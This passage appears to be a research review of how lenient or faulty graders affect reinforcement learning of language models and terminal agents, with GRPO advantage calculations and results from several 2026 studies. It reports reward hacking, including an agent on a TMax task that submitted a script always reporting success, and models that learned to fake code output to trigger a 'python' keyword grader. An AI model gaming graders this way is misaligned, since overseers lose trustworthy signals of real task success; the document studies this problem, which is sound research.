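Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the visitor-counting task. Two are correct, four forget to convert the times, and two crash without writing a file. GRPO gives them these advantages:

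| Attempts | Sound grader | Partly lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 with times not converted | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 with no file | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The sound grader makes only the correct attempts more likely. The partly lenient grader reinforces each wrong file as strongly as each correct one, so the agent learns to write a file but not to convert the times. The grader that checks for local dates gives the unconverted attempts an advantage of +1 and the correct ones an advantage of −1.

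Random errors do less harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, write the average reward as

E[reward] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

where r* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong attempt, and ρ⁻ is the chance that it rejects a correct one. The first term is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Correct attempts keep an average lead as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Random errors shrink that lead, which mostly slows learning.

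A repeatable grading error can make the wrong method earn more than the correct one. Suppose an agent that tries to convert the times succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise crashes without writing a file, while an agent that skips the conversion always writes a wrong file. If the grader accepted half of all wrong submissions at random, including missing files, trying would earn 0.8 on average and skipping 0.5. The partly lenient grader accepts every wrong file but rejects missing ones, so trying earns 0.6 on average and skipping earns 1, and training moves the agent away from the correct method.

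Yao and colleagues found an agent collecting this kind of reward on a TMax task. The agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares version numbers, and the grader checked whether the replacement matched the original. The original was broken and reported success for every input the agent tried. The agent noticed the bug, submitted a script that always reports success, and got full reward.

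### The same gap in every task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put deliberate errors into a grader to compare their effects. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could reward the models through a faulty grader and still track true accuracy. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 questions per step. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of answers right. Afterwards, they had these scores on 500 new questions:

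| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 10% rule comes closest to a partly lenient grader, because it passes near-misses. By about step 50, nearly all of the models' remaining wrong answers fell within the tolerance, so almost every attempt earned the reward and learning stalled.

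The same kind of error had very different effects with the two keywords because the models used them differently. They put "Certainly" at the start of mostly sound arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. In further runs with 51 three-word phrases, Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common a phrase was before training and on whether attempts containing it were more accurate than average. Rewarding a common phrase that went with wrong answers tended to destroy performance.

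The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. When the grader accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Likewise, the probability f can predict which graders survive the filter without predicting how they affect an agent.

In these experiments every task's grader had the same gap, whereas the graders in a real pool have different gaps. Two variations suggest that a mixture does less harm. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. When a correct grader replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered, because once every attempt passes the faulty grader, only the correct one still produces a learning signal. A minority of environments with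 correct graders might help a pool in the same way, although preventing the "python" collapse required a correct grader on every second step.

### A different gap in each task

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted, and specified the main analysis before collecting the data. The tasks are short Python problems from MBPP, with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in two sets of five runs, all on the same 250 tasks and each lasting 400 steps. One set rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra ones.

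Models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than models trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new problems. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Neither set of models learned much. Training added about two points on average, so even with that limit, the results don't rule out a loss of about a third of the improvement.

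The extra tests also had faults. In the runs with the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra ones, and Zhang audited them all. Under the first version of the audit's rules, 68.84% of these programs counted as wrong. That share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as later versions covered more cases in which the extra tests were at fault, for instance because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task ruled out. New rules could only lower the figure, so another round might lower it again. The experiment therefore compared loose tests with tests that sometimes reject good programs, so it may understate the harm from loose tests.

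Programs that failed the extra tests earned about the same share of the reward in the last quarter of training (15.2%) as in the first (14.5%). Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, and the share did not grow in them either, although the test for one of them could have missed a moderate rise. A likely reason is that each task accepted different mistakes, so no single habit earned reward on every task the way "Certainly" did.

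Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In a search that ran to September 2026, they found audits of graders for agents but no training studies. The evidence from terminal agents is less controlled.

### Discarding groups is also a solvability filter

Ivison and colleagues rely on their training algorithm instead of a solvability filter. The algorithm makes 32 attempts at each task, discards the group if every attempt earns the same reward, and keeps drawing tasks until it has eight groups with mixed rewards. Every attempt fails in roughly 40% of groups, or five to seven groups per step.

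This rule is itself a solvability filter, with the agent in training as the solver. A task contributes to an update only if at least one attempt passes and at least one fails. If attempts pass independently with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^32 − p^32

For a sound grader, p is the probability q that the agent's attempt is correct. For a partly lenient one, p = q + (1 − q)f. With f = 0.8, tasks contribute this often:

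| Agent's attempts that are correct | Sound grader | Partly lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 80.6% | 27.5% |

On tasks the agent cannot do, only lenient graders contribute to training, and every attempt they reward is wrong. Even a grader that passes just 10% of wrong attempts (f = 0.1) contributes 96.6% of the time. The rule also discards groups in which every attempt passes, so it favours sound graders on easy tasks and removes vacuous graders, which pass every attempt.

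Zhang found that very lenient graders often still fail some attempts, which keeps them from dropping out. On some tasks, every program that passed the original tests in a check before training had failed the extra ones. On these tasks, 76.8% of groups still had mixed rewards, and 94.6% of the rewarded programs in those groups failed the extra tests.

The rule has one advantage over a filter that runs before training. It discards a group only for the current update, so the task stays in the pool, and a hard task with a sound grader can start to contribute once the agent improves. The bias should therefore fade on tasks the agent learns to do, but it will persist on impossible ones. The rule also wastes compute, because five to seven failed groups add 160 to 224 attempts per step to the 256 used in the update.

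### Results for terminal agents

Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on TMax and on 12 other datasets with the same recipe. They tested the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of 100 tasks. Some of the scores, with standard errors, were:

| Training data | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |
| TerminalTraj | 52.5 ± 1.9 | 15.9 ± 1.1 |
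| TermiGen | 54.7 ± 2.0 | 21.2 ± 1.2 |
| TMax before repair | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |
| Endless Terminals | 62.0 ± 1.9 | 28.4 ± 1.6 |
| FACET | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 1.6 |
| TMax after repair | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |

Endless Terminals and FACET both use a two-sided check, and the agents trained on them came within 1.2 points of the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gap smaller than the standard errors. Both agents scored about eight points higher than the untrained model. If these pools contain many lenient graders, they did not prevent most of the learning. But Ivison and colleagues audited only TMax, so it is unclear how many lenient graders the other two contain. The tasks in Endless Terminals also seem easy, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview passed 92% of its attempts, and the filter's predicted bias is small on such tasks.

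Comparing results before and after repair comes closer to isolating the effect of leniency. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 12,440 environments, 88% of them because the audit had labelled the grader too weak. Repair raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 5.8 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. The 2.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could easily be chance. Training on the unrepaired data produced about two thirds of the final improvement on Terminal-Bench Lite and three quarters on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

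Training on TermiGen and TerminalTraj, which had larger shares of weak graders than TMax in the GPT-5.4 audit, gave the worst results in the table. Training on TerminalTraj lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These pools also differ in subject matter and have many other faults, so weak graders may not be the cause.

The scores could understate the harm from lenient graders. For each dataset, Ivison and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, because some runs collapsed late in training. This would hide a late collapse caused by lenient graders.

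Yao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on two selections from the TMax pool. Their recipe, RIVER, keeps about 3,500 environments that passed their audit, and the other selection was 3,500 environments chosen at random. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 12.5% on four terminal benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 17.7% after training on the random selection, and 19.4% after training with RIVER. The random selection thus produced about three quarters of RIVER's gain, although the audit had found faults in more than 60% of the pool.

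The remaining 1.7 points include effects other than leniency. The audit also removed environments with leaked answers, contradictory instructions and missing files, and the solver check with GPT-5.4 removed more. RIVER also penalises agents for repeating commands, which improved scores in a separate test. The paper does not say whether the random run used the same penalty.

An earlier run shows more obvious harm. Yao and colleagues trained an agent on unfiltered TermiGen tasks and gave partial reward for passing some of the tests. Its reward and its scores on similar tasks rose, but its benchmark scores fell. They attribute the drop mainly to the agent learning to pass a few tests and then stop. When they started from a model with broader prior training, the same setup improved benchmark scores. Lenient graders may therefore do the most harm to agents that cannot yet do the tasks. Discarding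 uniform groups also favours lenient graders most when training these agents.
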